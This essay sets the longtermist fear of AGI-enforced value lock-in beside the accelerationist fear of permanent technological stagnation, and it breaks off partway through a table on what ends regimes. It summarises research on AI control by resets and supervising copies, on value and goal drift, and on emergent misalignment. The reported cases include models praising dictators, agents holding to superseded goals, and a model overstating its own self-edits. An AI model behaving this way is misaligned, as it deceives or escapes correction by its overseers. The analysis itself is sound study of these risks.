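# Longtermist fears of value lock-in and accelerationist fears of permanent stagnation

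## The two fears and the terms they use

Value lock-in and permanent stagnation are two ways that advanced artificial intelligence, or the effort to control it, might settle the course of civilisation for good. In a value lock-in, one set of values or institutions comes to rule the world permanently. In a permanent stagnation, technological progress stops and never resumes. Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, worry mostly about value lock-in. Accelerationists, who want technology, above all AI, to advance faster and with fewer restraints, worry mostly about stagnation.

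*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes one way value lock-in could happen. In its scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, already exists, and one country, company or alliance has become the world's only dominant military power. This power wants to keep a certain constitution for ever, so it trains an AGI to understand the document, with the goal of enforcing it. It builds its robot soldiers and police to obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all. As the working systems learn and change, the regime reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their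 original goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

For a matching example of stagnation, suppose that a serious accident frightens governments into signing a treaty that bans work on advanced AI until all of them accept that it is safe. Every country joins, and an inspectorate gets access to computers in all of them. The ban then becomes permanent without anyone declaring it so, because showing that the technology is safe would take experiments that the ban forbids, and because any government that benefits from the status quo can refuse its consent. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, discussed enforcement in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. To stop anyone from programming AI, he said, an authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere",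 and an authority that strong could control the whole world.

Many proposals for restraint look nothing like this. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China ban runaway "intelligence explosions", verify each other's compliance, and hold back superintelligence until 2040. Its planners try to keep the arrangement reversible. Accelerationists fear a ban that can no longer be reversed, or never could be.

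### Who holds these fears

The longtermist case starts from the number of people who could live in the future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes a thought experiment in which Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for that long, Bostrom estimates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are possible. Extinction would prevent those lives, but longtermists who care about more than survival also take value lock-in seriously because it would determine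 what those lives are like.

MacAskill is the best known of the longtermists who fear value lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most detailed treatment of the subject, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make extremely durable institutions technically feasible. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build them.

Accelerationism is older and more loosely defined than its best-known current form, effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. *Forbes* has since revealed that he is Guillaume Verdon. The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, the movement to do the most good one can, which has close ties to longtermism and AI safety research.

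*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from Verdon's newsletter, argues that societies adapt by trying many things at once, and that regulation from above reduces the variety of things they try. Verdon supports this with Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, by which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. He concludes that over-regulation slows progress and that keeping civilisation in a "static equilibrium" is a recipe for catastrophic failure. Fisher's theorem is about inherited variation in living populations, so applying it to markets and regulators is an analogy. A reader can accept that variety helps a society adapt without thinking that physics or biology has proved it.

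In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that "not growing is stagnation" and names "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as the enemy. Thiel, who wrote about technological drift long before e/acc, adds a political fear. He told the Hoover Institution that new technologies are dangerous but that a society with zero growth is more dangerous, because people fighting over a fixed pie will drift towards autocracy. More recently he has put this in religious terms. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe picture the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who promises safety. In their account, AI safety researchers are unknowingly helping to build the treaties, harmonised rules and AI moratoriums that such a ruler would need.

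### Lock-in and path-dependence

"Lock-in" sounds simple and turns out to be hard to define. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do it by comparing what is uncertain before and after some moment. A feature of the long-term future locks in at that moment if two things are true:

- Before it, there was notable uncertainty about how the feature would turn out in the long run.
- After it, far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability.

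For values, this means that powerful actors might at first have come to hold any of many different sets of values. After lock-in, "all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced subset" of these, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it.

The probabilities here are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and for whom only things like the weather remain random. We can therefore be unsure whether a regime is locked in even when the observer would be sure. A lock-in doesn't have to last forever. The three authors count one that lasts for millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is.

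Their definition covers more than tyranny. Human extinction counts as a lock-in, and so would a scattering of independent space colonies that nobody could ever coordinate again. They concede a weakness in the definition, which puts a dictator's rash decision to fix his current opinions forever in the same category as a thoughtful society that has argued for centuries, stays open to argument, and is unlikely to change its mind.

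An alternative is to call something locked in when nobody can change it. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) comes close to this, since its definition requires that key aspects of a civilisation's future be almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that one must then settle whose abilities count. For example, it is unclear whether an AI ruler built to dislike a certain reform is able to carry it out. MacAskill makes a similar complaint in the Forethought essay, because in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in charge could change their society at any time but never do. Saying that nobody can amend the constitution in the opening scenario is therefore shorthand for saying that nobody with the power to amend it will ever want to, even if others do.

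MacAskill accepts the two-part definition as the best available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a society that has stopped changing. But whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence might affect the whole future, even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition. The definition also relies on "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction in it, and neither word has a precise threshold. So he prefers to speak of path-dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. On this view, a lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

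MacAskill looks in particular for *persistent* path-dependence, where an event could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how good we should expect even the distant future to be. He guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly things might go, will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. He offers no calculation, so the figure is best read as a measure of his conviction. It is a strong claim about one century, though it leaves about two thirds of the variance in place.

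### What would count as stagnation lock-in

Accelerationists have no equivalent of this definition, though it is easy enough to build one on the same pattern. Some point in time marks a stagnation lock-in if:

- Before it, technology might still have gone on to reach many different levels, including technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which nearly everything that can be invented has been.
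- After it, technology will very probably never rise much above a level far short of maturity.

Permanent stagnation is a halt in technological progress that will very probably never end. A halt at technological maturity does not count, because almost nothing would be left to invent.

Most complaints about stagnation concern something milder than a permanent halt. Suppose an economy's output grows by 2% a year because its technology improves. If a ban froze it for 20 years and growth then resumed at the old rate, output would remain about a third lower than it would have been, but it would keep rising, always 20 years behind. If regulation instead cut growth from 2% to 1% for good, output would grow 2.7-fold over a century instead of 7.2-fold, and the gap would keep widening. That loss is much greater, but progress would continue and could still reach any given level later. Under a permanent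 halt, output would stay where it is, and everything that further invention would have brought would be lost.

How much the difference between a delay and a permanent halt matters depends on whose interests one counts. Bostrom, considering the whole future, calls a delay of even several million years in making good use of the cosmos "brief". On that scale a lost decade hardly matters, and only a permanent halt is a catastrophe. But in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) observed that if we judge the future by what it does for the present generation, a delay of eighty years could itself be a disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would die before the benefits came. He left open whether we should judge it that way. An accelerationist who is angry about slow drug approvals may have a good case without believing in any permanent halt.

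Accelerationists often conflate these claims. In Andreessen's line, any absence of growth is stagnation, however short. Verdon complains that over-regulation slows things down. In The Nation's (2025) summary, Thiel believes that the West entered a long stagnation in the 1970s which will continue unless there is a radical shake-up, so he sees a way for it to end. The unrepealable worldwide ban comes much closer to a stagnation lock-in than any of these.

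### Both fears in one classification

Bostrom put the two fears side by side in a 2002 paper on existential risk, twenty years before e/acc existed. He defined existential risk as the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out, or that something permanently and drastically limits what it could become. The paper sorted such disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bostrom revised the scheme in 2013, using technological maturity as the dividing line, and the old classes match the new ones only roughly.

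| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | Whimper, in part |

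The accelerationist fear falls under permanent stagnation, which includes a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapses, and "plateauing", where progress levels off far below maturity. The longtermist fear that bad values will prevail permanently falls mostly under flawed realisation.

Bostrom listed a world government among both the crunches and the shrieks. In the crunch, the government, perhaps run by a religious or ecological movement, secures itself through surveillance or mind control and permanently stops technological progress. In the shriek, an intolerant government, which might be founded by a small group controlling the first superintelligence, masters advanced technology but allows only a small part of the good it could do. Bostrom's argument in the 2013 paper might support coordination strong enough to monitor everyone on Earth, since this could guard against catastrophic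 inventions. But in a note he warns that, without adequate safeguards, such coordination would create its own risk of permanent stagnation or of a flawed future under a repressive regime.

He did not think the two equally likely. In 2002 he gave the shrieks a substantial probability and rated a crunch much less likely than a bang, though he added that a marked slowdown in technology or the economy would be a reason to reconsider crunches. In 2013 he thought that rapid change made plateauing seem less imminent, and that a plateau was more likely to be broken over a longer period. These are one philosopher's judgments and are not based on a model, but they show that a longtermist could fear permanent stagnation without being influenced by e/acc. Some critics go further and treat the two movements as one ideology.

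The two sides share a fear, but it is far from obvious that they also share the deeper premise that decisions made this century cannot be undone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in is feasible. Verdon expects adaptive systems to outperform static ones in the long run, which suggests that a frozen society would eventually lose to a more adaptive one, if any were left. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that in the biblical story the one-world state "doesn't work" and Armageddon follows anyway. Whether both sides assume irreversibility affects what either can ask for. If later generations can repair a mistake, it makes sense to experiment and correct course, and only a mistake they could never repair would justify very large sacrifices now to prevent it.

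## How AGI could keep an institution's values from changing

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. In the Soviet Union and communist China, according to the economist Bryan Caplan, most ideological change came when a leader died and the next one thought differently. Other regimes have fallen to their own soldiers, or have adopted new values because new technologies changed how people lived. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could weaken or remove each of these causes of change.

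Their essay supplies a technical argument that earlier work lacked. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, had conceded that the discussion of lock-in in his own series of essays was "pretty hand-wavy". It was based on some informal notes by Riedel, a physicist, rather than an in-depth technical report. The later essay claims only that lock-in is feasible, so critics have to argue that a locked-in institution wouldn't work, not that it would be cruel or unpopular, or that almost nobody would want to build one.

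### Storing values in minds

A written constitution preserves little of its writers' judgement. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created, and they didn't write down enough of their views to settle it. Founders could avoid this by leaving behind a mind to consult, as in MacAskill's scenario. They could use whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would run a copy of a person's brain on a computer. Or they could build a new AGI mind and spend a long time discussing edge cases with it. It could also use a large store of data about them to predict what they would have said. Either sort of mind could hold values much subtler than a list of rules, such as a commitment to democracy or to whatever a certain group of people would have wanted.

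A mind stored as a computer file will decay as some of its bits flip. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of every bit and use the value that most copies have. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 times. More sophisticated error-correcting codes can make the error rate for long messages arbitrarily low while using a fixed multiple of the original storage.

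Running the mind also requires guarding against errors, since small mistakes could build up over many steps. The institution can perform each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work then grows as *w* log *w*, which stays manageable even for enormous calculations. In an online discussion of the essay, Finnveden judged that storing every bit as 25 bits would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but a small one for only the minds of a few decision-makers.

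These methods work only if errors are independent, and a meteor that hits a data centre destroys all its bits at once. The institution therefore also needs copies in many places, which only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could wipe out. Ord's *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, such a disaster would occur about once every million years on average. An AI civilisation should also be hardier than ours, since it could run on nuclear power through years without sunlight and would be immune to biological pandemics.

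Finnveden and his co-authors consider this part of their argument solid. That seems right, because most of it extends methods engineers already use.

### Giving the work to aligned AI

Preserved values only have an effect if somebody acts on them. Human officials and soldiers always have their own desires, and many coups succeed because the people who could have stopped them choose not to. In the three authors' scenario, AI systems aligned with the institution's goals replace these people. They call a system aligned if it pursues a goal at least as well as a very competent and motivated human would, and if its failures are accidents, such as misjudging a harvest, rather than attempts to bring the institution down.

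Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. The authors argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the problem, for three reasons:

- Human-level AI is enough, so nobody has to control a system much cleverer than its makers.
- The AI need not be competitive. A dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic power over the world, could ban rival systems and spend lavishly on inspecting its own.
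- The AI's values need not match the founders' exactly. Founders might prefer a close match that never has to hand over power again to a long line of human heirs.

The second reason makes the steps of the argument depend on each other. An institution could take its time over alignment only if it already dominated the world, but it would probably need fairly trustworthy AI to stay dominant in the meantime. According to the paper, if alignment fails altogether, misaligned AI is more likely to control the world than ordinary human politics is to continue.

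### Checking for drift

Error correction protects a mind from damage but not from value drift, a gradual and unintended change in goals that can happen even when the mind works perfectly. An AI that runs a country has to learn new facts and methods. If its goals were in a separate file that learning never changed, the institution could protect the file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's values may be too. Even a fixed goal contains concepts whose meaning can change. An AI told to protect "citizens" would someday have to decide whether an emulated brain is one.

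The paper's main safeguard is to reset the AI by reloading the original mind, as MacAskill's regime does. In a hard case, the institution tells this fresh copy only what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. Systems that do routine work go back to a tested state as often as possible. For jobs that take long experience, such as research, copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more and must approve each new design. Testers also run the systems through simulated crises and, if their tools are good enough, check their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

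An experiment with present-day AI agents gives this some support. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that several language models sometimes acted unsafely when they could draw on a memory of past experiences, but never did so in that test without it. Wiping the memory would have removed the problem, but also anything useful the agent had learned.

Defining drift is harder, because a mind that changes its verdict after learning something may have been corrupted or may understand the case better. The paper suggests two tests. One is to give the original mind a faithful summary of what its more experienced copy now believes, and see whether it concludes that the copy has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. The other is to give many copies the same evidence in different orders. If the order changes their verdicts, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

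Drift will also be hard to measure, because a language model's answers vary and two test runs of an unchanged model can disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes deliberately causing drift of known strength by training two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. A single overall score would have missed the change because it was concentrated in a few dimensions of the models' behaviour. An institution would therefore have to know which dimensions to watch.

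### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Under one proposal, the institution would counter effectively random drift by asking many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge the same question independently, then following the majority.

Suppose 11 copies vote, each has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, and all drifted copies favour the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong if at least six have drifted. The chance that exactly *k* have drifted is C(11, *k*) × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.9<sup>11−*k*</sup>, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of 11. Summing from *k* = 6 to 11 gives about 0.03%, or one vote in 3,400. With 21 copies, the chance falls to about one in 700,000.

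Now suppose that in 1% of cases some shared cause, such as a persuasive bad argument or a flaw from the original training, misleads every copy at once. Extra copies are no help in those cases:

| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong verdict, independent drift only | Chance with a 1% shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 1.0001% |

The risk in the last column never falls below 1%, however many copies vote. A 1% risk on each of 100 separate decisions gives a 63% chance of at least one wrong verdict. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

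If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the voters are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. This number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Correlations between the errors of today's language models are much higher than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors, so 30 votes were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model scored 90.5%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*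 (2025) found the most overlap in errors among accurate models and among those from the same developer, which suggests that a panel made up of copies of one AGI would share many of its errors.

Giving the copies different backgrounds may not solve this. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested a similar idea in competition mathematics by assigning different reasoning strategies to repeated attempts by the same model, and it didn't work. All these studies concern mistakes of fact or reasoning, and value drift may behave differently. Still, they suggest that voting corrects random errors but little else, so the institution would have to rely on resets and supervision to deal with systematic drift.

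### Halting philosophy, then technology

The supervisors might also be unable to handle some arguments. An argument might lead every well-informed copy to a conclusion that the original mind rejects, or leave the copies in permanent disagreement. "AGI and Lock-in" expects that in most cases engineers could find the cause and change the design. If they couldn't, a cautious institution could choose a safe but second-best option, then build simple AI filters to recognise the argument and keep it away from its systems.

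An institution even more afraid of drift could ban its own systems, and everyone else if it had the power, from doing any philosophy that might unsettle its values. Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because nobody would work out what was wrong with it.

The final step is to halt technological and social change as well. The paper argues that purely technological progress is not very likely to cause drift, but it does create situations that the founders never considered and that someone must interpret. If nothing new happened, the stored mind would have nothing left to interpret and its servants would have almost nothing left to learn. Value lock-in would then cause the permanent stagnation that accelerationists fear, because the institution would halt progress only to protect its values.

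An institution that halted progress too early might never be able to leave the Earth, where the ageing Sun will end complex life in one to two billion years. But the option of complete stagnation is also why the paper expresses particular confidence that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. For a trillion years, which would require space travel, the paper judges stability more likely than not to be possible if no aliens interfere, but says its arguments robustly support only a probability of at least 20%. It also acknowledges that not every source of drift can be identified and excluded. Its case for value lock-in is therefore strongest for a civilisation that can give up progress altogether.

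Limited evidence suggests that the topic of a conversation affects how much an AI drifts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three language models over long conversations. The models moved away from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy or therapy, and stayed generally stable in those about coding. An institution worried about drift would expect this pattern, though a change of character in a chat is very different from a change in ultimate goals.

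An institution might even have to halt philosophical reflection to keep its values. Thinkers who reflect for long enough might reach similar conclusions wherever they start. This could happen if some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, or if agents who reason alike across a very large universe have grounds to compromise between their values. An institution that kept reflecting would then end up near those shared conclusions, and could preserve different values only by refusing to think certain things through. The paper takes this possibility seriously and accepts that it would make part of its claim false.

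Whether reflection converges is an open question. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to simulate when different people would reach the same "reflective equilibrium", the state in which they have adjusted their principles and judgements until these fit together. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that when language models agreed on who was to blame in a moral dispute, the values they appealed to were also more alike. This is weak evidence for convergence, because the models may share much of their training and the paper also reports that the format of the debate affects the verdict.

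### Immortal things that change anyway

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Individual people change their values within one lifetime. Software can be copied forever, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots". Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values would sit in a separate module that learning leaves alone, as some people imagine.

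Hanson's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* doesn't address resets or supervision because it was written in August 2022, two months before *AGI and Lock-in* first appeared online. It does refute the simpler idea that immortality prevents change. The later essay also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that supports Hanson's case, suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

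The examples are less convincing as an objection to the full design. Firms and nations are made of people who leave, die and quarrel, and no nation has been able to restart its founders and ask whether it has gone astray. Software is the closest comparison. An old program stays the same if nobody touches it, but the machines and other programs around it change until it no longer works, and then people rewrite it. A stored mind would have the same problem, because it would stay the same while the world it had to judge changed. It could learn about the new world and risk its values drifting, or the institution could stop the world from changing. Hanson's objection therefore leaves lock-in possible, but it makes the extreme option of stopping change look more necessary, unless AI can learn without changing its goals.

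### What further training does to a model's values

Researchers can test that last condition on a small scale with language models. These tests can show how a model's values change, but they can't show how long an institution would last, because the models are not AGI and the tests cover only hours or weeks.

One result suggests that training a model on a narrow task can also change its goals. A well-behaved model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code may begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exist before the training starts. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced the rate of broadly misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero. Engineers who can find such directions may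 therefore be able to teach a model new things without changing its general character.

Both parts of that conclusion should be treated with caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

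Ordinary training also changes a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely set its values. In one model, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps.

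The next stage teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. With standard data, it usually changed the model's values much less, though it still moved support on climate change by up to 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. When they built a dataset where those values clearly differed, this stage reshaped the model's values too.

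In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training could remove a value that earlier training had put in. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained three models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, using five sequences of training methods.

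The removal test used 11 versions of one model, with leanings that ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of imitation training on a roughly balanced mixture of Republican and Democratic answers brought every version back to the middle. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left more of the old leaning in place, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could restore balance from certain starting points.

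A model's training history also affected how easily its answers could be changed. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Among models with two stages of training, those that had been neutral throughout switched on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had leaned Republican from the start switched on 2%. Further training was more effective than these instructions. It switched about a quarter of the answers in models that had kept their first leaning, and 83% in models that three stages of training had moved from Republican to Democratic.

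The experiments suggest that someone who wants lasting values should instil them early and never contradict them. But values can also spread unnoticed. In the same experiments, small "student" models trained only on a partisan model's answers to tasks such as school mathematics problems picked up some of its political leaning. If an institution used its working AIs to train their successors, one system whose values had drifted could pass them to many others. A vote among those systems could then fail to correct the drift, because their errors would have the same cause.

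### What long use does

Models can also change their answers without retraining, because of what they have read or written in a session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts, but only 10.8% after doing its own research. Debate also changed GPT-5's choices of action in 40.6% of cases. The safety questions were ones on which two models had initially disagreed, so the rates for less contested values are probably lower.

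An institution would give its AI an explicit goal, and newer models are better at keeping to one. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift further from their instructions in long tasks under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the test in which an agent manages a simulated stock portfolio. The agent was told to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift.

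The experimenters then gave the newer models a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had steered away from its goal, along with the full record of its decisions. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, the experimenters changed the official goal halfway through. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old one. Resets therefore have a weakness, because a fresh copy has no drift of its own but has to learn the situation from somewhere, and its predecessors' record can pull it off course.

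Small corrections can work surprisingly well when an AI's behavior drifts. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions with AI agents, most of them on software. They gave snapshots of one long session to 23 models and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. Seventeen models drifted from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The drift appeared early instead of growing steadily, and condensing the session's history, as these tools do to save space, didn't reliably undo it. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly every case. Other inserted text had some of the same effect, however, so the reminder's content may matter less than the interruption. The study measured only the models' manner, which can change without a change in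 their values.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes the closest experiment to an AI that maintains its own constitution. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. They could rewrite it, test the new version in trial conversations, and either continue or stop. Across 54 runs, the same core of honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts. It lasted even through a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds, although about 30% of the distinct words in that model's prompts were typically new each time. GPT-4o once called its changes a "remarkable evolution" when it had mainly swapped adjectives and section labels. The two Claude models always chose to stop, usually within a few rounds.

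These values lasted without an outside supervisor or a protected file, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve a constitution. But a regime can leave its constitution unchanged long after it stops obeying it, and Stroganov measured only the text of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them.

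## How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

Storing a regime's values is no use once the regime has lost power, and nearly all past regimes lost it within a few centuries. Anyone who thinks a regime could now last for millions of years has to explain what ended the earlier ones and how AI would prevent the same things from ending this one.

### How long states have lasted

Survival analysis, which is used in medicine and engineering, measures how the risk that something will end changes with its age. The hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate for states is constant, a state that has stood for 200 years is as likely to fall next year as one that has stood for 20. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) reports that an early study of 42 ancient empires found a constant hazard rate.

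A much larger study found that states do age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, then repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both sets, the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years after infancy, so few people live past 100, while a few states have lasted much longer than the rest (*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis*, 2023).

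Luke Kemp, a co-author, describes two checks on the ageing pattern in BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The pattern remained when the team used both early and late estimates of when states began and ended, which historians often disagree about. It also remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families lose power or fight over the succession.

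Selection may explain part of the levelling-off. If some states are sturdier than others from the start, the fragile ones fall early, and the survivors make old age look safer than it is for any single state. But selection would also tend to hide ageing, which makes the steep rise in the first two centuries more convincing evidence of ageing.

These data are an imperfect guide to value lock-in because a state can end while its values survive. Kemp's dataset records an ending when Rome changed from a republic to an empire. It also records one when a warlord or a coup replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, though the new rulers might keep much of the old system of government. Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which are usually said to have lasted about a thousand years each.

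A state can also survive without locking in its values, because it may have to reinvent itself to survive. Tim Lenton, another co-author of the study, said in the University of Exeter's announcement that some societies came through crises and lasted much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process".

Conquering more territory doesn't seem to have helped states last. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities since 3400 BCE, includes nearly 700 large polities that lasted at least 50 years. Most of them, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

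### What has ended modern regimes

Regimes usually change more often than states do. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a regime as the formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. It records more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016, including 45 in Bolivia and 7 in Sweden.

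In the fairly stable decades from 1880 to the First World War, between 1% and 5% of existing regimes broke down each year. In 1848, the year of revolutions, about 20% did. At a constant rate of 1% a year, half of all regimes would break down within 69 years, compared with 14 years at 5%.

Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a new regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, treat Iran from 1925 to the Shah's flight in 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve and her co-authors split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve's has 925 regimes and Geddes, Wright and Frantz's has 487.

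Coups were the most common cause of breakdown in the longer dataset, counting both military coups and those by palace or party insiders. Changes directed by the rulers themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic, were also very common. War between states ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. The rarest cause listed was a leader's natural death.

A dictator's death rarely creates an opportunity for change, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die*, which covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of these cases, against 43% when the leader left in some other way. The 87% is high even without this comparison, which is a little unfair because people who stage coups or rebellions often want to bring down the regime along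 with its ruler.

Even regimes built around one person usually outlast that person. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher says that about 80% of these "personalist" dictatorships do. Their rulers are vulnerable to coups in the early years, before they have purged their rivals. Those who have ruled for 20 years, as Vladimir Putin has, most often leave power by dying in office.

So a ruler can become harder to remove over time, even though states tend to become more fragile as they age. Selection could also explain some of this, because weak rulers don't last 20 years.

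### Removing the causes one at a time

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill accepts that societies have always been in flux but thinks they could stop changing, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. He argues that advanced technology could remove most of what has caused societies to change.

| What has ended regimes or changed their values | What could prevent it | What could still go wrong |
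|---|---|---|
| Leaders age and die | Longer lifespans, or digital copies of leaders | Most regimes already survive a leader's death |
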